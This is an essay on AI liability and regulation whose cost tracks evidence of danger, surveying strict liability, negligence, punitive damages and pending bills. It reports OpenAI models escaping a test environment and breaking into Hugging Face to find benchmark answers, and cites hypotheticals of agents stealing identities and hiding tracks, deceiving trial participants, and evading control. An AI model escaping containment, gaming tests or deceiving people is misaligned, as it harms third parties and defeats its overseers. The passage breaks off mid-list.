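# AI regulation whose cost rises or falls with the danger AI proves to pose

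## What it means for a rule's cost to follow the danger

A self-scaling instrument is a rule whose cost to AI developers changes with evidence of danger, without a new law each time. Examples include a law that makes developers pay for the harm their models do and a law that requires tighter security once a model can help someone build a weapon. Such rules appeal to people who want some regulation but cannot agree on how much, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes wide disagreement among experts about risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of human control. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought that harm to a whole society could come within months.

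In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany makes a related proposal. He wants legislatures to pass laws now that take effect or tighten automatically as AI advances. His examples include unemployment benefits that respond to job losses and limits on training data that grow stricter as models improve. A self-scaling instrument is narrower because it adjusts only the amount the developer has to pay or the precautions it has to take.

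### Harm that the price leaves out

The economic case for charging developers at all rests on external harm, which falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers and is therefore left out of the product's price. In *The case for AI liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. If it had robbed the user, the user could have switched to a competitor, and the developer would have lost a sale. The strangers can't put that pressure on the developer because they aren't its customers.

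A model by the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, makes the size of the gap explicit. One developer sells an AI product to some or all of N identical households. A household that buys it gains a benefit u and suffers an expected harm I of its own. If it foresees that harm it will pay at most u − I, so the market already gives the developer a reason to keep I low. Each user also imposes an expected loss E on every household, whether that household bought the product or not. The developer's own exposure to this loss is χE, where χ is 1 if the developer suffers like any one household and 0 if it does not suffer at all. Leaving aside what a trial release might teach, the developer releases the product if

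u − I ≥ χE

while release is good for society only if

u − I ≥ (N + χ)E.

With a million households and χ equal to 1, the developer gives external harm about a millionth of the weight society would, and with χ equal to 0 it gives that harm no weight.

### Acting before the harm or charging after it

A government can try to close that gap before anyone gets hurt (lawyers say "ex ante") or afterwards ("ex post"). Safety standards and licences apply beforehand, so a developer pays to comply even if its models would never have hurt anyone. Damages come afterwards, and a developer owes them only if its models hurt someone. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and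 what each system costs to run.

Disagreement about the risk makes the choice harder. A fixed standard costs roughly the same however dangerous AI turns out to be, so the people who set it must first estimate how likely the bad outcomes are. Their estimate is the assumed danger. The realized danger is the harm that AI goes on to cause, or the risk that it later turns out to have posed. If the two differ, a fixed rule continues to reflect the assumed danger until someone passes a new one. Weil argues that such prescriptive rules therefore need a social consensus about risk before they can pass, since their costs come up front and grow as the rules get stricter. An approval system like the one for new drugs has the same problem, because a regulator must separate acceptable from unacceptable risks while the experts still disagree.

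Waiting for the experts to finish is also risky. Bommasani and colleagues describe the problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific assessment of AI safety. Measures adopted early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or delay measures until it is too late for them to work.

Carbon taxes have met the same problem. In *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, published by a climate-sceptic foundation, the economist Ross McKitrick thinks that people with opposite views of global warming might accept a small tax if the government used the revenue to cut other taxes. But they disagree about later rates. People who see a grave threat want a firm commitment to steep increases, while those who don't regard any planned increase as a cash grab. Economists can compute an optimal path for the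 tax, but neither camp trusts the models. McKitrick and Lee (2017), in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, find the same pattern in a theoretical model of voting, where wider differences of belief weaken support for a fixed policy but not for a tax that updates with the evidence.

A rule whose cost follows the danger still requires someone to estimate the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, concedes that any programme for reducing AI risk rests, at least implicitly, on some estimate of how large the risk is. A rule that scales with the danger can change who makes that estimate and how much evidence they have when they make it.

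### Four instruments and their signals

The observable thing that sets the developer's cost is the instrument's signal. It differs a good deal among the four main candidates.

Liability makes a developer pay damages to the people its models harm, so the cost depends on the harm victims have proved and the value a court has put on it. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Weil argues that liability scales automatically with risk.

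A Pigouvian levy, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, is a charge on an activity equal to the harm the state expects one more unit of that activity to cause to others. Its size depends on the state's estimate of that harm, so the levy is self-scaling only if the state revises the estimate as evidence comes in.

The rate of a contingent tax follows a published index, by a formula that legislators set in advance. McKitrick proposes a carbon tax that would start at about $10 a tonne and then follow the measured temperature of the lower atmosphere over the tropics. An AI version would need its own index, perhaps a count of serious incidents.

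A capability trigger imposes duties once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from extracting that advice and thieves from taking the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. How soon someone expects these costly safeguards to be required therefore depends on how soon they expect such a model, and someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

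### Three questions for any such rule

Whether an instrument's cost really follows the danger comes down to three questions:

1. Does the cost differ between a world where AI is safe and one where it is not?
2. Does it differ before the damage happens?
3. Who has to estimate what?

The cost of a flat licence fee does not follow danger, because developers pay the same whether AI proves safe or dangerous. A levy based on expected harm can have the same flaw, though it is harder to see. If officials guess the harm wrongly and never correct the guess, developers still pay the same in both cases, because the levy follows the danger officials assumed. The cost of a capability trigger depends on what models can do, so it follows danger only as closely as capability does. A highly capable model may never hurt anyone, and a less capable one may do great damage if people use it carelessly.

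Timing matters because no payment can undo a catastrophe. The lag is the delay between a change in the danger and the matching change in what developers pay or must do. For damages, it can run to years. Weil answers that developers respond to the liability they expect, well before any court makes an award. This seems right, but what they expect depends on their own beliefs about the risk. In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, charging a developer for the external harm its product actually causes produces the best outcome for society as long as the developer and society hold the same beliefs about risk. A more optimistic developer expects a smaller bill than society does and releases products that society would hold back, and a developer who is certain that its product does no external harm always releases it.

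The model assumes that firms are optimistic about danger and does not measure that optimism, so it cannot show how large the problem is among real AI companies. But the problem is hard to avoid. Until harm occurs, a charge on realized danger works through the firm's own assumption about the danger, and a firm with a product to sell has a reason to assume the danger is low.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, ranks policies by how much the state must know to apply them. Strict liability requires the least, because the state only has to measure the harm that occurred. To set a corrective (Pigouvian) tax, the state has to know the expected harm. To write a good safety regulation or judge negligence, it must also know what precautions cost or what the activity is worth to the people engaged in it.

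Oil tankers show why the difference between actual and expected harm matters. Shavell (2010) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that the danger of a spill depends on the strength of the hull and how much fishing and tourism there is nearby, and that no practical tax could account for every such detail. In his model, the state therefore taxes every operator at the average expected harm, which is too much for safe operators and too little for dangerous ones. A court that rules after a spill only has to add up the damage. It loses this advantage if nobody can trace the damage to its source or if the victims do not sue, so Shavell suspects that a tax may suit air pollution better.

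Weil draws a similar distinction between carbon and AI. The contribution of a tonne of carbon dioxide to climate risk is fairly clear, but nobody can easily trace a particular climate loss to a particular emission. He expects the reverse with AI, where victims could often trace a harm to a specific system, but it would be very hard to price how much a decision inside a laboratory adds to the overall risk. The case for preferring liability to a tax depends heavily on this prediction.

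Estimating the harm in advance has a large advantage because a firm can often afford to pay for a risk when it could not afford to pay for the accident. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm can pay a $10,000 tax on the expected harm. If the accident happens, it can cover only a tenth of the loss, so liability for the rest gives it no further reason to be careful.

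### An invented example with three worlds

Suppose one developer's models cause external harm over five years, and the harm takes one of three courses. A sceptic and a worried person assign different probabilities to each course. The example and all its figures are invented.

| | External harm | Five-year total | Sceptic's probability | Worried person's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | $20 million a year | $0.1 billion | 95% | 50% |
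| World B | $2 billion a year | $10 billion | 4.9% | 30% |
| World C | $20 million a year for three years, one event of $500 billion in year four, then nothing | $500.06 billion | 0.1% | 20% |

The firm can pay at most $100 billion for the event in World C.

Each person's expected harm is the total in each world multiplied by its probability, summed over the three. In billions of dollars, and without discounting later years:

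Sceptic: (0.95 × 0.1) + (0.049 × 10) + (0.001 × 500.06) ≈ 1.1

Worried person: (0.50 × 0.1) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.20 × 500.06) ≈ 103

The two answers differ by a factor of about 95. World C accounts for nearly all of the difference. It makes up $100 billion of the worried person's figure and almost half of the sceptic's, even though the sceptic puts its odds at one in a thousand.

No single fixed charge suits both people. The sceptic would accept $1.1 billion over the five years, but by the worried person's estimate that covers about 1% of the expected harm. The worried person's figure of $103 billion is more than the firm could pay even for the catastrophe, and in World A it is roughly a thousand times the harm done. The midpoint, about $52 billion, is 48 times what the sceptic thinks justified and half of what the worried person does.

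If the fixed charge were replaced with one equal to whatever harm occurs, and the firm could pay any bill, it would owe $0.1 billion in World A, $10 billion in World B and $500 billion in World C. The sceptic would expect the firm to pay about $1.1 billion, and the worried person would expect it to pay about $103 billion. Each would expect a charge equal to the harm they expect, even though they still disagree about the danger.

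The firm can pay only so much, however, and in World C at least $400 billion of the harm goes unpaid. The charge may also take years to distinguish one world from another. It separates World B from World A quickly, because the harm in World B is a hundred times that in World A from the first year. But in Worlds A and C the harm is $20 million a year for the first three years, so the charge is the same in both. To tell them apart before year four, a regulator would need a signal other than harm, such as a capability test or a near miss.

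## Making developers pay for the harm that occurs

Strict liability comes close to the charge in that example, but it is the exception in American law. Most tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as careless injuries) in the United States arises from negligence (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Under negligence, a developer's costs depend on both the harm and how a court judges the developer's conduct.

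### What a victim has to prove

In the earlier example, an AI agent stole strangers' identities while building an internet business for its user. To recover their losses from the agent's developer, the strangers would have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

Duty means that the developer owed reasonable care to people like those harmed. According to Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, it is still unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

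Breach means that the developer failed to take that care. According to Weil, Rhode Island law would currently require the strangers to identify a specific precaution the developer had failed to adopt, and they may not be able to. The harm must also have been foreseeable. Legal experts interviewed for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said that break-ins by AI agents could become easier to call foreseeable as more of them happen. To that extent, negligence law responds to evidence of danger, because each published incident makes it harder for the next defendant to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

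To prove causation, the strangers would have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the theft. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque models and long supply chains put victims at a systematic disadvantage in gathering such evidence. But the law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software.

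Finally, the court has to put a figure on the loss, and the developer pays only for what the court counts. Money taken from a victim's bank account is easier to value than the weeks the victim spends arguing with banks.

### Where negligence loses track of the danger

At the breach stage, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but probably not whether anyone should have built a system of that kind, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. He observes that courts treat driving the same way. If the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, they will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but they generally won't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

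This is a prediction, since there are few precedents. In principle, the standard of reasonable care gets stricter as the risk grows, so a court that knew an agent was dangerous could demand more of its maker. But the court can demand only precautions that someone can describe, and as Weil notes, no one currently knows how to build AI systems that stay safe at any level of capability. A developer could therefore follow every established practice, release a system that did enormous harm, and owe no damages.

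Strict liability removes the breach stage of a negligence claim and keeps the others. In an invented example, a release would earn a developer $60 million after it pays for all the usual safety work, and would cause an expected $80 million of external harm. The product is worth to customers only what they pay for it. An experimental safeguard would cost another $20 million and cut the expected harm to $30 million. Under negligence, the developer skips the safeguard because no court would fault it for leaving out something experimental. It releases the product and keeps $60 million, while society as a whole loses $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by releasing without the safeguard and make $10 million by releasing with it, so it buys the safeguard. If there were no safeguard, it would not release the product.

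Economists class buying the safeguard as care and holding back the release as activity, which for an AI developer includes how many models it releases, how soon and to whom. Negligence law mostly governs care, and only the kinds of care that are already standard. Weil thinks strict liability mainly adds an incentive to invent new precautions, since nobody can write a rule requiring a safety technique that does not yet exist.

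The table applies both rules to the three worlds from the earlier example. It assumes that every victim sues and proves the harm, and that the careful developer took every precaution a court would expect.

| | External harm over five years | Collected under strict liability | Collected under negligence from a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0 |
| World B | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
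| World C | $500.06 billion | about $100 billion | $0 |

Under strict liability, the amount a developer pays differs clearly between the worlds, but under negligence a careful developer pays the same in all of them. However, in World C all but $60 million of the $100 billion collected under strict liability comes after the catastrophe. The gap between payment and harm in that world matters much more to the worried person than to the sceptic. Weighting the worlds by their own probabilities, the sceptic expects the firm to pay about $0.7 billion for $1.1 billion of harm, and the worried person expects it to pay about $23 billion for $103 billion of harm.

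### Frazier's objections and Weil's replies

Weil wrote that liability "scales automatically with risk" in reply to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who had defended a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil argues that people bring claims only when they have suffered real injuries, so the total bill grows with the injuries and nobody has to agree in advance on how many there will be. The prospect of paying that bill gives developers a continuing reason to look for cheap ways to prevent harm, including ways no regulator has thought of.

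Frazier thought it too early to rely on tort law, because norms around AI are still forming. Weil draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who disagree about the risk should prefer a system that does not require them to agree first. This is a good defense of strict liability but a much weaker defense of negligence, because a court needs some norm to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Frazier's objection therefore still has force against negligence law, which most American plaintiffs would have to use today.

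He also doubted that judges and state governments have the technical expertise to apply liability consistently. Weil agrees that governments know little about AI risk, but says this favours liability, because it would give the companies with the expertise a reason to use it. Weil also points out that strict liability would spare courts from judging whether a developer was careful enough in a highly technical field. Courts would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which can be the hardest part of the case when several companies are involved in a single agent.

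The third dispute is over whether liability would create a patchwork of state rules. Weil answers that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it sets no rules for developers to comply with. A developer would have the same incentive everywhere to make its systems safe enough to justify the liability they create.

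That last claim is too strong. It would hold if every state adopted the same strict rule, but MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills that differ widely. Some make developers and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) jointly liable, while others protect companies that follow risk management practices. These differences are still easier for developers to handle than conflicting technical standards, because a developer can sell one product nationally and pay different amounts in different states. Weil himself accepts that there is an argument for a single federal liability rule.

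Other critics worry about innovation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who favour a smaller role for tort law, point out that AI may also benefit people who never pay for it. If developers can't charge for all the good they do, charging them for all the harm could discourage some worthwhile projects. Weil replies that he would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for harm. He accepts that excusing them from some of it could make sense if liability prevented more unpaid benefit than harm and no better-targeted subsidy were available. Both conditions depend on facts that nobody has measured, so someone who thinks AI is safe and hugely beneficial may reasonably remain unconvinced.

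### The law in December 2026

American courts could in principle adopt strict liability for AI on their own, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they are unlikely to under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence claims have pushed companies towards better computer security, and Calo thinks they could do the same for AI.

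Porcaro suggests that the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities, which covers activities such as blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste, could extend to AI. Courts apply strict liability to these activities because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes care, and he argues that the same is true of advanced AI and digital infrastructure. But courts have traditionally identified such activities by their risk of physical injury and property damage, whereas many AI harms so far involve data or money. He concedes that the argument might fail.

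Plaintiffs can also use product liability, the law of defective products. A court allowed such a claim to go ahead against the developer of an AI chatbot in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case discussed in UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The plaintiff has to prove a defect, which can involve asking whether the developer took reasonable care, even though product liability is often described as strict. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, would define the most capable AI models as products and bar the defence that a model acted autonomously. But to decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer's safety protocols were reasonable and whether its testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. A developer that met these standards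 might pay nothing even if its model did great harm.

Rhode Island legislators have twice proposed a stricter rule. Weil helped design Senate Bill 358, which would have made a developer liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. A committee recommended holding the bill for further study on 18 March 2025, and FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists no later action. A committee made the same recommendation for a successor, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), whose members employ about 231,000 people in the state, had written to the committee that day to oppose the bill.

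Even a strict liability bill can leave out a lot of harm, as H 8052 does. Developers would be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only if the system behaved in a way that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in a human adult. The court would therefore still apply a test of fault, but to the AI's conduct rather than the developer's. A developer would have a complete defence if the system had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The bill also excludes conduct that the user intended. If a terrorist deliberately used a model to help make a weapon, the victims could not use the new rule against the developer and would still have to prove negligence.

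People harmed by a model might even be worse off than they are today. In the bill's 2025 counterpart, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the standard-of-care defence applied to strict liability claims. The 2026 version extends it to liability under the common law and existing statutes. A developer that tested its model too little could perhaps escape a negligence claim it would lose today, if the model had behaved no worse than a careful person would.

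The Trump administration supports liability but not new liability law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing law works better than new rules. Weil warns in the same article that current law could leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. The main federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a program acts by itself. Relying on existing law therefore means relying largely on negligence, which has the weaknesses already described.

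Several members of Congress want to go further:

- Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, as announced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A law firm's analysis, Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, notes that liability would be strict for unreasonably dangerous or defective products.
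- Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 discussion draft combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would cover financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents around the start of October 2026. It would expose both developers and operators to civil and criminal liability, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. The developer's liability depends on fault, which Hawley described beforehand as reckless design in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).
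- Representative Lori Trahan published a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc adds, which makes this the closest of the four to the strict liability column in the table.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supports, would instead limit developers' liability by restricting lawsuits over "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports. A developer that qualified might owe damages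 for an accident that seriously injured 90 people but none for one that seriously injured 900, so its costs could fall as the danger rose. This makes the bill the hardest of these proposals to defend as regulation whose cost rises with danger, whatever its other merits.

Congress might also override state AI laws. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would displace state AI laws and give developers a federal duty to design against catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so the wording of a clause overriding state laws could affect developers' liability more than all the bills meant to expand it.

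The European Union has revised its product liability directive. The new rules apply from 9 December 2026 and will make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios. Tran reads the revision as a recognition that people harmed by AI have trouble obtaining evidence. But claimants still need to show a defect, and the directive compensates only individuals, so a company whose systems were damaged by an AI agent would need another legal basis for its claim. The EU never adopted a separate proposed directive on AI liability.

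### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. On 21 July OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible and called the incident unprecedented, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. This should have been an easy case for liability, because the victim was an established company with technical staff, and the developer was rich and had admitted that its models did it.

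The models also accessed accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, and those affected included a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The known losses were small. By late July, the only data reported compromised were the answers to a hacking benchmark, which Porcaro calls fairly benign. Hugging Face also had to investigate and repair its systems, which included reviewing more than 17,000 recorded actions.

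Identifying the source of the breach took about ten days. The models escaped around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own test until staff found evidence in its logs on the weekend of 18 July. It notified Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

Ten days is very fast by the standards of litigation, and it supports Weil's prediction that victims will often be able to trace AI harm to a particular system. But OpenAI made the connection, using its own records. Hugging Face had worked out that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose model it used. If OpenAI had not checked its logs, or had not disclosed what it found, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue. The Future of Life Institute bill would require developers to keep such records for six years and let a court assume the worst if they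 were missing. This would help only victims who had already identified the developer.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the models had done so that researchers could study it, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences. When The Next Web reported this in *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither request, and nothing obliged it to. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss, so a court awarding damages would have had little reason to use it.

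Delangue said in August that he had no plans to sue, the Independent Tribune reports. We can only guess why, but the provable loss was probably small compared with the cost of a novel lawsuit against a much larger company. He had also praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation, and Hugging Face's business depends on working with other AI companies.

The law was also uncertain. The federal hacking statute requires intent, and no court had decided how to establish it when a program commits the intrusion without a human directing it. In a negligence case, the two sides would have argued over whether OpenAI could have foreseen what happened. Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test environment properly. Delangue's version could well have helped OpenAI in a negligence suit, although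 The Next Web considers it the more expensive one for the company. An unprecedented escape sounds like something nobody could have foreseen, while a badly configured test is a familiar kind of carelessness. Under strict liability, the two sides would not need to argue about foreseeability.

More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which may be a step towards action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, according to Axios. Eastland reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed an incident involving its own models, a White House task force told developers to report such incidents at once and remedy the harm. The task force said there would be consequences for developers that did not, but did not specify them.

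As far as public reports show, OpenAI has paid Hugging Face no damages for the break-in. A small award would have fit the principle of paying for harm done, since little harm was done. People worried about AI would reply that the break-in mattered because it showed that much larger harm was possible, and ordinary damages do not cover harm that did not occur.

### How much of the harm becomes a bill

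For a developer to pay for a harm, someone has to trace it to the developer's model, the victim has to make a claim, the claim has to succeed or settle, and the payment has to cover the loss. The share of harm that becomes a bill is the product of the four rates. Suppose that victims trace 80% of harm, claim for half of what they trace and succeed in half of those claims, and that a successful claim recovers 60% of the loss. The developer then pays

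0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%

of the harm it causes. Strict liability would help mainly with the third rate. If it raised the success rate from 50% to 90%, the developer would pay about 22%. These percentages are invented, because AI litigation is too new to supply real ones.

Developers have less incentive to be careful when they pay for only a small share of the harm they cause. In the earlier example, the experimental safeguard cost $20 million and prevented $50 million of expected harm. The developer would buy it only if it had to pay for at least 40% of the harm, so with a 22% share it would not buy the safeguard even under strict liability.

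The firm's payments could still rise in proportion to the danger. If it paid for 12% of the harm, it would owe $12 million in World A and $1.2 billion in World B, a hundredfold difference that matches the difference in harm. If that share were known and stable, a court or legislature could cover the rest by multiplying damages, in this case by a little over eight.

The share is unlikely to be stable, though, because it depends on the kind of harm, and some kinds will hardly ever lead to a successful claim. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the examples of AI-generated misinformation and election interference. It also describes a developer that publishes technical details, helping its competitors catch up and pushing the leading companies to take less care. No court would hold that developer responsible for an accident at another company. Governments are often immune from suit,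 and a foreign developer may have no assets that a court can reach. If AI proved dangerous mainly in these ways, developers' bills could stay low while the harm grew.

Capability may also affect the share of harm that victims can trace. The agent in the identity-theft example covered its tracks. A more capable one would presumably do this better, so victims would trace a smaller share even as the total harm grew. Better logging and forensic tools would raise the share, and which effect will be larger is hard to predict. No fixed multiplier could correct for a changing share, because courts could not infer from the damages before them how much harm had gone untraced.

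## Charging for disasters no company could pay for

Even when it is clear which developer caused a harm, the developer may not be able to pay for it. Such a firm is called judgment-proof, and the threat of damages gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond the amount it can pay. In World C of the earlier example, the firm could pay only $100 billion towards a $500 billion catastrophe.

Suppose the firm has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe and is considering two safeguards, one that would halve the probability and one that would halve the damage. Either would cut society's expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. Halving the probability would cut the firm's own expected payment from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the firm would spend up to $1 billion on it. Halving the damage would save the firm nothing, because paying for a $250 billion catastrophe would still take everything it has.

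In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil describes an AI system that kills a million people, causing damages that would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. He said in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, that would pay for about 1,000 deaths. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, or after a disaster that stopped the courts from working.

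Two main proposals would make developers pay anyway. One would raise the damages for smaller harms to include a charge for the possible catastrophe, and the other would require developers to buy insurance before anything goes wrong.

### Punitive damages for what might have happened

Punitive damages are damages beyond the plaintiff's own loss. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using them to "pull forward" the liability a developer would escape in a catastrophe. Courts would award them for harms that were small enough for the developer to pay for but could easily have been far worse.

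Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the developer also released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and it was partly luck that this came to light in a drug trial.

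Weil's formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where:

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that nobody could in practice compensate, which means the size of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, the ordinary kind that cover the plaintiff's own loss.
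- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions that reduce the plaintiff's expected harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

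Suppose that releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that the court values each life at $10 million. Then

N = 0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion.

A plaintiff who suffered 1% of the compensable harm would receive $800 million if the elasticity were average and $400 million if it were half the average. The lower award might go to a patient who fell ill because the system misread a decimal point, since training it to read decimals would do little to stop it from deceiving people.

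Now suppose the jury thinks the chance of extinction was one in 100 million. N falls to $800 million and the first plaintiff's award falls to $8 million, although the injury and the developer's conduct are the same. These punitive damages depend on someone's estimate of a loss that hasn't happened, so the charge is again based on assumed danger, whereas compensatory damages are based on actual losses. In the three-worlds example, the sceptic would put N at $0.5 billion (0.1% of $500 billion) and the worried person at $100 billion.

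Weil would leave the estimate to juries, who would hear experts from both sides. Evaluators could help by listing ways the system might have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that a capable system would have done it. They would then multiply these by the harm and add up the results. The total would be a lower bound for N, because the list might be incomplete. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of training or release. Hindsight would mislead the jury in both directions. The accident shows that something was wrong with the system, which makes the risk look higher, but the developer will probably withdraw the system afterward, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

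In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts that juries would do this imperfectly. He argues that their errors matter little if they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect. He also points out that juries would face a narrower question than whether AI will end humanity, because they would consider one system that had failed in a known way.

These are good reasons to prefer a jury's estimate to one a legislature makes years earlier. But nobody could check whether juries were biased, because there is no record of past extinctions to show whether one in a million or one in 100 million was the better estimate. A developer and its critics would each accuse the jury of favoring the other side.

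CT also causes a problem when the amount of compensable harm is uncertain. Suppose that, at release, the system had a 10% chance of doing $100 million of compensable harm and a 90% chance of doing none, so that CT, the expected compensable harm, is $10 million. If the harm happens, the plaintiffs' losses are ten times CT, and the formula awards them a total of $800 billion, which would again make the developer judgment-proof. Weil suggests that, in practice, the court could instead estimate how much compensable harm the system had actually done. The punitive damages would then total $80 billion, but the developer would have only a 10% chance of owing them, so it would expect to pay $8 billion for a risk that costs society $80 billion.

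Even without this problem, larger risks soon produce awards that nobody could pay. N is $80 trillion for a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. The formula can therefore charge a developer in full only for fairly small risks of catastrophe, but many of the people who most want such a charge believe the risks are large.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a rule that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk. Hanson's *Foom Liability* addresses a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners noticing or acting, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. He reasons that for every disaster of this kind there should be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm in such cases and require them to carry insurance. They would owe

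D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the victims' loss, and M and F are numbers fixed in advance, with M above zero and F above one. Hanson writes N for the exponent, but k avoids confusion with Weil's N. It counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
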